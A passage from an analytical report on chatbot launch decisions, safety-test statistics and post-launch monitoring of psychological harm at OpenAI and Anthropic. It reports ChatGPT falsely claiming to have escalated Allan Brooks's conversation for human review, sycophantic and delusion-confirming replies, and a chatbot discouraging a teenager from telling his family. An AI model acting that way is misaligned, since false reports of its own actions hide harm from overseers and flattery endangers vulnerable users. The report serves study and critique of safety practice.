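One possible defence of the decision is that some of the June model's gain on the longer test was specific to that test. The June update cut self-harm violations from 14.8% to 3.3% in about a month, and the model may, for instance, have learned the simulated users' habits. On the test that grades a single reply about self-harm, the June model, Sol and Luna scored almost the same, at 0.937, 0.934 and 0.932. But those scores would also fit a model that responds well at first and worse as a conversation goes on. OpenAI had acknowledged a year earlier, after a wrongful-death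 lawsuit, that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, so it had reason to take a decline on the longer test seriously.

### Weighing self-harm against factual errors

The update's main benefit was accuracy. OpenAI tested the models on three sets of prompts that tend to produce factual errors: ordinary factual questions, questions where users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors on all three. Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% fewer on the other two sets. Both models also did better than GPT-5.5 Instant on OpenAI's medical tests.

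The company can't compare these percentages directly with the self-harm results, because both come from deliberately hard prompts. It has to estimate how many people each problem affects in ordinary use.

Suppose 1.8 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, which is OpenAI's 2025 estimate applied to 1.2 billion users. The other figures are invented. If the update raised the share of these users who get a seriously bad reply from 1% to 3%, it would affect 36,000 more people each week. Suppose also that 12 million people a week ask a medical, legal or financial question and act on the answer. If the update cut the share who are seriously misled from 2% to 0.8%, 144,000 fewer people would be seriously misled each week. The launch would do more good than harm only if a bad reply to a suicidal person were less than four times as harmful as a misleading answer to someone else, which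 few people would accept.

If the share of bad replies rose only from 1% to 1.1%, the increase would affect 1,800 more people a week. The launch would then be worthwhile unless a bad reply was more than 80 times as harmful as a misleading answer. The decision therefore depends mostly on what happens in production traffic, which OpenAI's online experiments were supposed to measure.

A test of moderate size could have ruled out a large increase. To detect a rise from 1% to 3% reliably, OpenAI would need about 760 users with signs of suicidal planning in each group. At the estimated rate, that means about 510,000 weekly users per group, which ChatGPT easily has. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% would take about 28 million weekly users per group. A real test would need more users because detectors make errors. OpenAI's null result may therefore be strong evidence against a tripling but very weak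 evidence against a modest increase.

OpenAI could also have launched the update but sent conversations about self-harm to the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. It had been testing a system that switches sensitive conversations to another model since 2025. If the system had caught 90% of the self-harm conversations, the 36,000 extra bad replies in the first example would have fallen to 3,600, and nearly everyone would still have had the more accurate model. The company would have had to keep an old model running, and some users would have noticed an abrupt change of personality at a vulnerable moment. That seems acceptable for a few weeks while developers worked on the regression.

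Independent testing did not settle the matter. Transluce's evaluation, published at the end of August, covered only models released up to July 2026, so it did not include the August versions of Sol and Luna.

### The same justification in March

OpenAI had used almost the same argument five months earlier, when it launched GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. The violation rate on the single-reply self-harm test had risen from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 10.5% for the new model, and the rate on the dynamic test from 8.0% to 8.9%. OpenAI acknowledged both regressions, reported no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm in online experiments, and promised to investigate the disparity after launch. In August it repeated the promise without reporting what it had learned from the March investigation.

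The benefits in March were less impressive. OpenAI advertised faster replies, richer answers from web searches, and fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends. Scores on the HealthBench medical test fell from 55.4% to 54.1%, and the model became worse at handling emergencies, particularly at judging when to ask for more information before sending someone to a doctor. But violations on emotional reliance fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the self-harm regression on the dynamic test was small enough that it might have been noise. Weighing the benefits against the harms could have favoured the launch, but because the gains were largely in convenience, this would have been mostly because the measured harm was small.

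An offline test that shows a regression and an online test that shows none can both be accurate, because most real conversations are easier than the test cases and ChatGPT's filters catch some bad replies. But if a clean online result always overrides an offline regression, the offline test can't block a launch. The company should decide beforehand how large an online test has to be before its result can override an offline one.

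### Why "not statistically significant" does not mean safe

In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the models behind ChatGPT's voice mode with GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for free ones. On prompts taken from real voice conversations, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes this as a slight regression that is not statistically significant.

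A result that is not significant can mean either that the two models are equally good or that the test was too small to tell them apart. The confidence interval helps to distinguish these cases. If the old and new failure rates are p₁ and p₂ and each model answers n prompts, the interval is approximately:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n}

GPT-Live-1 failed on 18% of the prompts and its predecessor on 12%. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but it was probably below about 270 per model, because with more the difference would have been significant by this formula. With 200 per model, the interval runs from an improvement of 1 point to a worsening of 13, so the result would be compatible both with no change and with failures having more than doubled. A test of that size would miss a real rise from 12% to 18% about 60% of the time.

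OpenAI would have needed about 660 prompts per model to show that failures had risen by no more than 5 points, assuming the two models were equally good. A margin of 2 points would have required about 4,100. Running the same prompts through both models and comparing the replies pair by pair could reduce these numbers, because some prompts are hard for any model.

GPT-Live's other results were better. On synthetic prompts, which OpenAI wrote from its policies and converted into speech, the emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. The self-harm score improved on both synthetic and real prompts. OpenAI warns that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use, where conversations have longer histories and users keep steering the model towards an unsafe reply. Emotional reliance develops through that sort of repeated contact, so the decline on real prompts deserves more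 weight than the gain on synthetic ones.

OpenAI added safeguards to this launch. The voice system checks the conversation as it happens and can interrupt a reply, play a safety message, display sources of help or end the call. These measures suit a conversation that turns to suicide better than one in which a lonely user grows too fond of the voice, because there may be no single sentence that calls for an interruption when attachment is the problem.

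The August card has the same problem with sample sizes. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the new models and the GPT-5.5 versions on its tests for users under 18. Yet Sol scored 0.808 on eating disorders, up from 0.635 for the June model. By the formula above, a gain that large would have been significant with about 50 conversations per model. If OpenAI meant the statement literally, either the test used fewer conversations than that or the company applied a stricter threshold because it was making many comparisons. If the under-18 self-harm test was equally small, a score of 0.98 would have to fall to about 0.82 before OpenAI could expect to detect the decline.

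Similar reasoning gives rough estimates for the dynamic tests. The rise in self-harm violations from 3.3% to 9.9% would be significant only with more than about 110 independent replies per model, and the rise in emotional reliance violations from 1.1% to 3.9% would need about 240. At 170, the true increase could be anywhere from 1 to 12 points on self-harm and as large as 6 points on emotional reliance. The actual number of replies may be much higher, because replies within one conversation count for less than independent ones. A model that validates a user's despair in one reply will probably do so in the next.

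A reader therefore needs the number of conversations as well as the number of replies, and an interval that allows for this clustering. For the online experiments, the reader needs the number of users in each group, the number who showed signs of crisis, the length of the experiment, and the definition of an undesirable response. OpenAI has all of this and could publish it in a few lines without revealing anyone's conversations.

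Chance can also produce a false alarm. OpenAI ran Sol through 21 safety tests of text, images, simulated users and under-18 users. If nothing had changed, about one test would have shown a significant difference at the 5% level, and that difference would have been as likely to be an improvement as a regression. OpenAI found significant regressions on three tests (gore, sexual content and self-harm in the dynamic test), which is more than chance would easily explain.

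OpenAI changed its tests again for the next update. Its October 7 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on MentalHealthBench and reports on under-18s under the heading "Safe Completions", where the August card had "Disallowed Content". More tests are welcome, but checking whether the October models are within a margin of the August ones requires scores for both on the same version of the same test. This is especially important for teenagers, because OpenAI had introduced separate under-18 tests only two months before.

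### An outside verdict on ChatGPT for Teens

On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It was assessing ChatGPT for Teens, a set of prompts, filters and interface features that OpenAI had announced on August 18. These turn on for accounts known or suspected to belong to people aged 13 to 17. The institute had tested ChatGPT in July and early August, and it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of account after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all.

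Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer teenagers in crisis to help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have, and it fell below the 95% threshold on three of the five severe harms. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) also reports that the teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that keep users talking, but still used other language that encouraged them to stay, even during a crisis.

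The institute also tested the alerts meant to warn parents. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Other testers tried for up to an hour. More than a dozen new accounts produced no alerts, though some accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did produce them. If alerts on new accounts worked a quarter of the time, the chance of seeing none in 12 attempts would be about 3%.

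OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny. The alerts may well depend on a user's history, as the institute suspects. If so, tests on new accounts would understate how well the alerts work for long-standing users. But a teenager can reveal a suicide plan on the first day, and a parent who has just linked an account would expect a warning.

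The institute attributes some of the deterioration between its before and after tests to the teen mode, but OpenAI had also replaced ChatGPT's default models on August 6, during or after the first round. Some of the deterioration could therefore come from GPT-5.6. If so, the assessment is outside evidence that the August update made replies to people in crisis worse. To separate the two causes, the institute would have needed to test the new models without the teen features.

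OpenAI's scores are less reassuring than its summary of "strong performance." On the August under-18 tests, Sol scored above 95% on sexual content and self-harm, but 92.1% on emotional reliance, 87.2% on gore, 86.5% on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, and 80.8% on eating disorders. These tests use hard cases, so the scores don't show how the institute would have graded the same replies. Sol could also have missed many referrals and still scored high on self-harm, because OpenAI's metric may not count them.

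The institute may be biased against AI companies because it campaigns for children's safety, or toward them because it takes money from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates. It says it has full editorial independence. Common Sense Media has credited OpenAI with progress before. In October 2025, it and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the user's condition, but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

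The institute wants OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version and keep under-18s off ChatGPT until it is safe. But in the institute's own tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even after the tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A ban would lead some teenagers to register as adults and lose the protections that do work. OpenAI would have to get better at detecting age before a ban could do much good, and better detection would also bring more teenagers under the existing safeguards.

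At the end of October, OpenAI announced a Community Safety Report for 2027 and tighter limits on practical information about weapons for under-18s (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The new limits concern violence and do not address missed referrals.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks whether a model could substantially help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or speed up AI development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed GPT-Live before launch and, according to OpenAI, determined that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly reach the "High" level in any of these categories without help from a more capable model. Emotional reliance is not one of the categories, and OpenAI does not report that the group considered the fall from 0.88 to 0.82.

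OpenAI also has tests that can stop a model before its own staff use it, which its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the safeguards for public release in terms of misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Psychological harm to an ordinary user fits neither category well.

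In 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as launch-blocking. The 2026 launches are consistent with that promise if someone with the power to stop them examined the regressions and decided they were not real or not serious. The published card for GPT-5.3 Instant doesn't identify who made that judgement or what result would have changed the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI made a deliberate exception or never applied the rule.

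The people who decide whether to launch are under pressure to increase use. In October 2025, the same month OpenAI released a safer default model, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to the New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, he wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

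The memo shows that the product team had a numerical target for daily users, though it does not prove that growth decided any of the 2026 launches. OpenAI has published no numerical limit on how much worse a new model may be with people in distress. If a candidate model raises use by 1% but does somewhat worse on a self-harm test, the team knows how much the launch would help it reach its target, but the safety result is open to interpretation.

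OpenAI had given up business for safety reasons before. In 2020 its staff argued over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create artificial friends, which many users fell in love with. Some staff thought the arrangement was risky, and others thought adults should be free to choose. The companies parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025 Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. It said it would ask a new council of outside experts how this might affect users' well-being. When a company consults experts after announcing a plan, they can change its details more easily than they can stop it. In August 2026 OpenAI was still using a filter to block graphic erotic content.

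Employees are an uncertain check on launch decisions. Some spoke to the Times anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, spoke openly. She had tested the company's technology around the time of the Replika debate and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance about eating disorders and suicide. Some of the later harm, she said, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". When people like her leave, the public may learn more about past decisions, but the company loses employees who might have objected to future ones.

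A better arrangement would give the power to delay a launch to someone whose pay and goals do not depend on how much people use the chatbot. The head of the product could appeal to the chief executive, who could overrule the delay but would have to explain why in writing. A determined chief executive could still launch, but there would be a record of who had accepted which risk.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is the closest parallel to OpenAI's August decision. Anthropic reported that the new system prompt largely fixed the regressions on suicide and self-harm, whereas OpenAI relied on its online experiments and promised to monitor. Fixing a problem and retesting gives stronger evidence that the released chatbot is safe, provided the retest uses conversations the developers hadn't seen when they wrote the fix. A retest doesn't show who at Anthropic could have stopped the launch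 if the new prompt had failed.

### Lawsuits over release decisions

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one filed that August by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager. He began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. Khaleej Times reports that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him instructions.

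A case like this starts from one person's conversations, but a release decision is based on averages over many. The decision becomes relevant when a court asks what the company knew and whether it took reasonable precautions. Emails from users, objections from testers and a poor score on a self-harm test can help show that the company foresaw the danger. A plaintiff would still have to connect the decision to the death, which is difficult if the previous model might have given the same reply.

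In August 2026, on the day it launched GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a document reporting a significant regression on long conversations about self-harm. If a user of the model came to similar harm, the family's lawyers would certainly quote that document. OpenAI could cite its online experiments in response, but would then probably have to disclose how large they were.

Lawsuits can therefore make a company more careful but also less open. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes its regressions gives plaintiffs evidence that wouldn't exist if it had never run the tests. Courts and legislators could correct this by treating the failure to test for a known danger as negligence in itself, and by giving some credit to a company that set a limit in advance, kept to it and published its results.

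## Monitoring conversations after launch

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 despite poor results on long conversations about self-harm, it promised to keep monitoring the model in use. After a launch, a company can finally see how all kinds of people talk to the model, in conversations of any length. But once everyone has the new model, no one is left on the old one for comparison, so it is harder to tell what caused a change.

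### From a sample to an alarm

Monitoring starts with a sample of conversations, and how the company draws it affects the results. *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's tool for analysing Claude conversations without staff reading them, gives two sampling methods. Picking conversations at random gives each one equal weight. Picking replies at random, then analysing the conversations they came from, gives long conversations more weight. If 99 conversations have 10 replies each and one has 1,000, the long one is 1% of the conversations but contains about half the replies. A company worried about delusions that build up over hundreds of messages should sample replies. To estimate how many people are affected, it should sample users.

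The company then has to find the few relevant conversations. Phang and colleagues searched for emotional cues with 25 classifiers, each of which used a language model to answer a question. Five broad classifiers covered themes such as loneliness or dependence, and each of the other 20 ran only if a related broad classifier gave a positive result. This let the team make about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them.

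A detector that checks each message, and flags the conversation if any message triggers it, will wrongly flag long conversations more often than short ones. If it is wrong about 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless conversations with 10 messages and about 63% of those with 100. If the detector looks for signs of dependence, an update that only made people talk for longer would seem to have made them more dependent.

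The next step is to grade what the detector finds. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small, cheap model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, from "none" to "severe". Severe distortion of beliefs, which included confirming a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

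The smaller model kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model could meet it while rating every severe case as moderate.

Finally, the company needs a rule for raising an alarm. If it graded a million random conversations a week, it would expect about 760 severe cases at Anthropic's rate, with a standard deviation of about 28 from chance. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal, at about 843 cases, would go off by chance about once in 14 years. A real rise of 15% would trigger it in the first week about 85% of the time. A slow rise could go unnoticed, so the company should also compare each week with a fixed period in the past.

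### Changes that look like a change in the model

That calculation assumes only the model has changed. Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, and rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

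The researchers do not conclude that the new models caused the increase. The rates rose over several months, whereas a worse model should have had an effect as soon as people began using it. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude. People talked more about risky topics such as relationships, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those topics.

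Better models could even have caused part of the increase by making fewer basic errors. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 600 contain basic errors and 50 others contain psychological problems. If a new model halves the number with basic errors, users might rate only 700 conversations. The 50 with psychological problems would then rise from 5% of the total to 7%, although their number hadn't changed.

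A new detector can have a similar effect. If it finds 90% of bad replies where the old one found 75%, the count rises by a fifth even if the number of bad replies stays the same. The company can correct for this by running both detectors on the same conversations for a few weeks. To correct a longer trend, it would need to run the new detector on old conversations, which it may have deleted. Anthropic used rated conversations for its trend because it keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time.

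Reported rates also depend on definitions. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while its figure of 0.05% of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so the two don't measure the same behaviour. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these because it would keep refining its definitions and methods.

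A new model can also change what users reveal and which users stay. If it gently asks unhappy people whether they are thinking of suicide, more of them will say yes, and the count of users at risk will rise because the model has improved. The count of emotionally reliant users will fall if the model is so cold that lonely people leave.

If the old model is safe enough, keeping a control group on it is the best protection against mistaking other changes for effects of the update, because shifts in the user base, the detectors and the definitions then affect both groups. Without a control group, the company can at least compare the two models on the same topics and have every new detector grade a fixed set of conversations.

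### Measuring risky behaviour instead of harm

A company can also monitor what its chatbot writes instead of trying to judge users' mental states. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study from November, built detectors for eight behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm:

- Claiming consciousness, including a wish to go on existing.
- Claiming human experience, such as a childhood or a sister.
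- Claiming a physical body, as in "my hand is on your back".
- Claiming emotions, beyond polite phrases such as "I'm happy to help".
- Encouraging attachment by asking the user to stay because the chatbot needs or would miss them.
- Presenting the chatbot as better than human relationships or a substitute for them.
- Promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence.
- Helping the user spy on someone or expose their private information.

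Any of these may be harmless in a single reply, and the researchers do not treat a single instance as proof of harm. But a company can use a detector to flag replies in which the chatbot claims to miss someone, and track how often they occur.

Labelled examples were scarce, so the team created them. For each behaviour, software wrote 700 single messages and 300 scenarios of up to six turns, all meant to provoke it. Several models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, produced 47,062 usable replies. Another model, usually GPT-5.4.2, judged each reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority verdict became the label. Of the 373,873 labels, 2.7% were positive. One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4%.

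The team then compared several detectors. The cheapest, a classifier, converts a reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning and uses them to estimate the probability of each behaviour. A language-model judge, which costs much more, reads the reply alongside a full definition of the behaviour. The two can also be combined, so that the judge reads only the replies the classifier flags. The team set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of cases, and counted a behaviour as present only if the judge also detected it.

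| Detector | Precision | Recall | Reduction in judge calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap classifier alone | 0.76 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Language-model judge alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0% |
| Cheap classifier, then judge | 0.86 | 0.76 | 73% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds. Both are averages over the eight behaviours, measured on replies that a person had labelled. The two-stage detector was wrong in 14 of every 100 flags and missed 24 of every 100 real cases. It was more precise than the judge alone because two detectors had to make the same mistake to cause a false alarm. All the detectors did worst at recognising claims of emotion.

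The low-compute classifier avoids a larger share of judgements in ordinary conversations, where fewer replies look suspicious. The researchers tested the detectors on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models. Checking every reply for every behaviour would have taken about 80,500 judgements. The classifier reduced this by 97.1%, to about 2,300.

The detectors also showed that risky behaviours cluster. The two-stage detector flagged at least one risky behaviour in 14.9% of 6,237 replies to people from the study of delusional spirals. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as average to do the same. A company could therefore trigger its alarm on runs of flags, which are more worrying than isolated ones.

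The study can't show how common these behaviours are. In the real conversations, the team checked only replies that a detector had flagged, so nobody knows how many cases the detectors missed. The precision of 0.86 comes from a test set rich in positive examples and would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where real cases are rarer. In WildChat, the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%, which is hard to reconcile because the two-stage detector flags a reply only if the judge also flags it.

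Role-play also makes the results harder to interpret. In conversations that Replika users had posted online, the judge found claims of a physical body in 26.7% of replies. Most of these replies contained stage directions, such as a description of a hug. The researchers had left role-play out of their training data, and it is unclear whether the judge was right to count it. A company that runs a companion app would have to decide whether role-play counts before it could interpret its own figures.

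The study also doesn't show that anyone was hurt. It has no information on what happened to users afterwards, and the delusion transcripts came from people who had already reported psychological harm, so the transcripts can't be used to estimate how often the behaviours lead to it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to monitor whether a chatbot encourages attachment, since relationship-seeking chatbots increased users' attachment, though not their distress, over four weeks.

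The list also omits ordinary flattery. HH, the withdrawn GPT-4o update, could have praised every bad business plan it was shown without triggering any of the eight detectors. The seventh behaviour covers promising to agree, but not actually agreeing, so a chatbot could confirm a delusion in every reply without exhibiting that behaviour. A company that adopted this method would need to add detectors for flattery and agreement.

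### What companies report from real conversations

OpenAI's main estimate from production is that undesired responses fell by 65% to 80% after its October 2025 update, but it did not publish the underlying rates. A 65% fall could be from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and these would leave very different numbers of people at risk. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis lines, added reminders to take breaks and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. It credits the fall in self-harm failures to the new safeguards as well as the model. The figures are therefore better evidence of improvement in ChatGPT as a whole than in the model alone.

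A shift in users over a few weeks is unlikely to explain declines this large, and the automated tests and the clinicians also found improvements. But the company chose what to measure and when to publish. Steven Adler has warned that AI companies tend to release analyses that reflect well on them, according to Santa Clara University.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a million conversations. Keeping one per user left about 639,000, and in roughly 38,000 of those people wanted personal advice. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the advice conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those where the user did not. Users pushed back most often when discussing relationships.

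Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations with the same kinds of pressure and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7. It tested the new model by having it continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test favours newer models somewhat, because it consists of older models' failures, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed. Still, the company found a specific weakness in real use and tested the next model for it. Repeating the original measurement on conversations with Opus 4.7 would be more convincing.

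Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Character.AI appear to have published nothing comparable about psychological harm in their users' conversations. Microsoft tested its detectors on artificial and public conversations, not on conversations from its own chatbot's users.

### Following risk from one conversation to the next

Most of this monitoring treats each conversation separately, so it may not connect a suicide plan someone mentions on Monday with an innocent-looking question about medicine they ask on Thursday. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

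In May 2026, OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. A specially trained model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, the wider set of updates improved safe responses by 50% and 16%, respectively.

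OpenAI did not give the starting rates, and the tests used conversations designed to be difficult, so these figures can't be compared with the production figures from October. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contain mistakes. A false note that a user had planned suicide could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question about medicine as a crisis.

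The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and violence, but not delusions or emotional reliance, which may depend even more on what happens over weeks. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) argues that monitoring of psychological outcomes beyond acute crises is still rare. It compares the monitoring needed to clinical supervision, in which a therapist regularly discusses cases with someone who can notice gradual problems and step in. For a chatbot, this would mean tracking conversations across sessions and deciding beforehand who has to act on a warning.

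### The Allan Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks's case shows why someone has to act. Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in May 2025, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the world's digital infrastructure was in danger.

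Adler later ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and published. They flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming Brooks's uniqueness, according to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Judging how unusual these rates are requires the rates for ordinary conversations, since a lenient classifier might flag a lot of polite encouragement. But a company that routinely ran the classifiers could have made that comparison and looked for users with extreme scores.

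There is no public evidence that OpenAI was running these classifiers on live conversations at the time. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI had the tools to detect the problem, but either did not use them or did not act on the results.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report itself. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Hours later it said the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Both claims were false. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found them so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to escalate conversations, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not. A false promise like this can hide harm from the company, because a user who believes it may not report the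 problem another way.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" and offered his transcripts. The team told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he asked for the case to go to the safety or legal team, he got a general message about chatbots making mistakes, and a third attempt went no better. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

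Brooks was also unusual in recognising the delusion. Sharma and colleagues found that in Claude conversations where people seemed to have acted on false beliefs, most still held those beliefs, and these users gave more thumbs-up than average. A company that waits for complaints will therefore hear little from some of the people who most need help.

Human reviewers can't read every worrying conversation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. If OpenAI's 2025 rate still holds, 1.8 million of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes on each user would take 3,750 full-time reviewers, even with no false alarms. Reviewers therefore have to concentrate on the most urgent cases and on random samples that show what the detectors get wrong.

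### Privacy against detection

To notice someone's slow decline, a company has to follow that person over time. The resulting record could be more intimate than a medical file, and a hacker, an advertiser or a divorce lawyer might want it too. ChatGPT already stores some information of this kind. *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a report on a study of ChatGPT's stored memories. The study found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without the user asking, and that 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

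Akpinar and colleagues suggest examining only the chatbot's replies, testing detectors on artificial and public conversations, encrypting the results and deleting them when they are no longer needed. They also warn against using the detectors' flags to judge individuals. This is a sensible way to compare models, but replies often repeat what the user has said, so they can contain private information too. Replies can also be hard to interpret without the user's messages, since an ordinary phrase like "Trust your instincts" is dangerous advice for someone who wants to stop taking antipsychotic medication.

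Anthropic has a model read the conversations and shows researchers only summaries of large groups. This protects users' privacy but makes mistakes harder to notice. For example, when Sharma and colleagues looked for people who treated Claude as their master, their classifier also flagged people who made Claude call them master. The summaries happened to reveal that error, but the researchers also found that some summaries did not match the underlying conversations.

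Group summaries also can't help an individual in danger, but a company doesn't need to identify its users to decide whether an update has made the chatbot worse. Phang and colleagues followed heavy users for three months by linking classifier results to internal user numbers, without storing the conversations for the study. Even a label such as "potentially dependent" is sensitive, so a company should link results to user numbers only for a limited sample and delete the links afterwards.

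Contacting a person or sending their conversation to a reviewer is a greater intrusion and needs a stronger reason, such as an immediate risk to life. If people learn that any sad message may lead a stranger to read their conversation or contact them, some of those most at risk will stop mentioning suicide. The company would then be less able to help them, and its figures would appear to improve.

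### Letting outside researchers see the data

The companies hold nearly all the evidence about how people use their chatbots, and they have an interest in what it shows. Adler could check ChatGPT's replies to Brooks because Brooks gave him the transcript and OpenAI had published the classifiers. Donated transcripts help researchers study how a delusion develops, but they come from people who know that something went wrong, so they can't show whether an update increased the number of such cases.

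Anthropic tested a broader form of access in the spring of 2026. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. They saw only group results. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and information that would help people misuse Claude, but they were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections.

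The pilot was slow and expensive. The researchers could not read Claude conversations to check their questions, so they tested them on WildChat, where people use chatbots more casually. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described ways around its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed.

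None of the three studies looked at whether a new model had harmed vulnerable users. The Oxford team came closest, finding that users were more positive when Claude was warmer. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how people fare later. But the pilot shows that outsiders can study private conversations without reading them, which weakens the argument that privacy rules out independent research.

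For release decisions, the outsiders' task could be narrower and cheaper. They could set a few definitions, such as what counts as confirming a delusion, and have each company apply them to the old and new models after every major update. Sharma and colleagues have published their classifier instructions so other companies can use them. An outside team would still need to check the sampling and the detectors. The company could review the results for accuracy, but it should not be able to use that right to withhold a result it dislikes.

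## What drug safety monitoring can teach

A company can read what its model wrote in chat logs, but it can rarely tell from them whether the user later lost a job or went to hospital. Drug regulators instead collect accounts of what happened to people who took a medicine, and try to judge whether the medicine was responsible. They need this practice, called pharmacovigilance, because the trials before a drug's approval miss many of its side effects.

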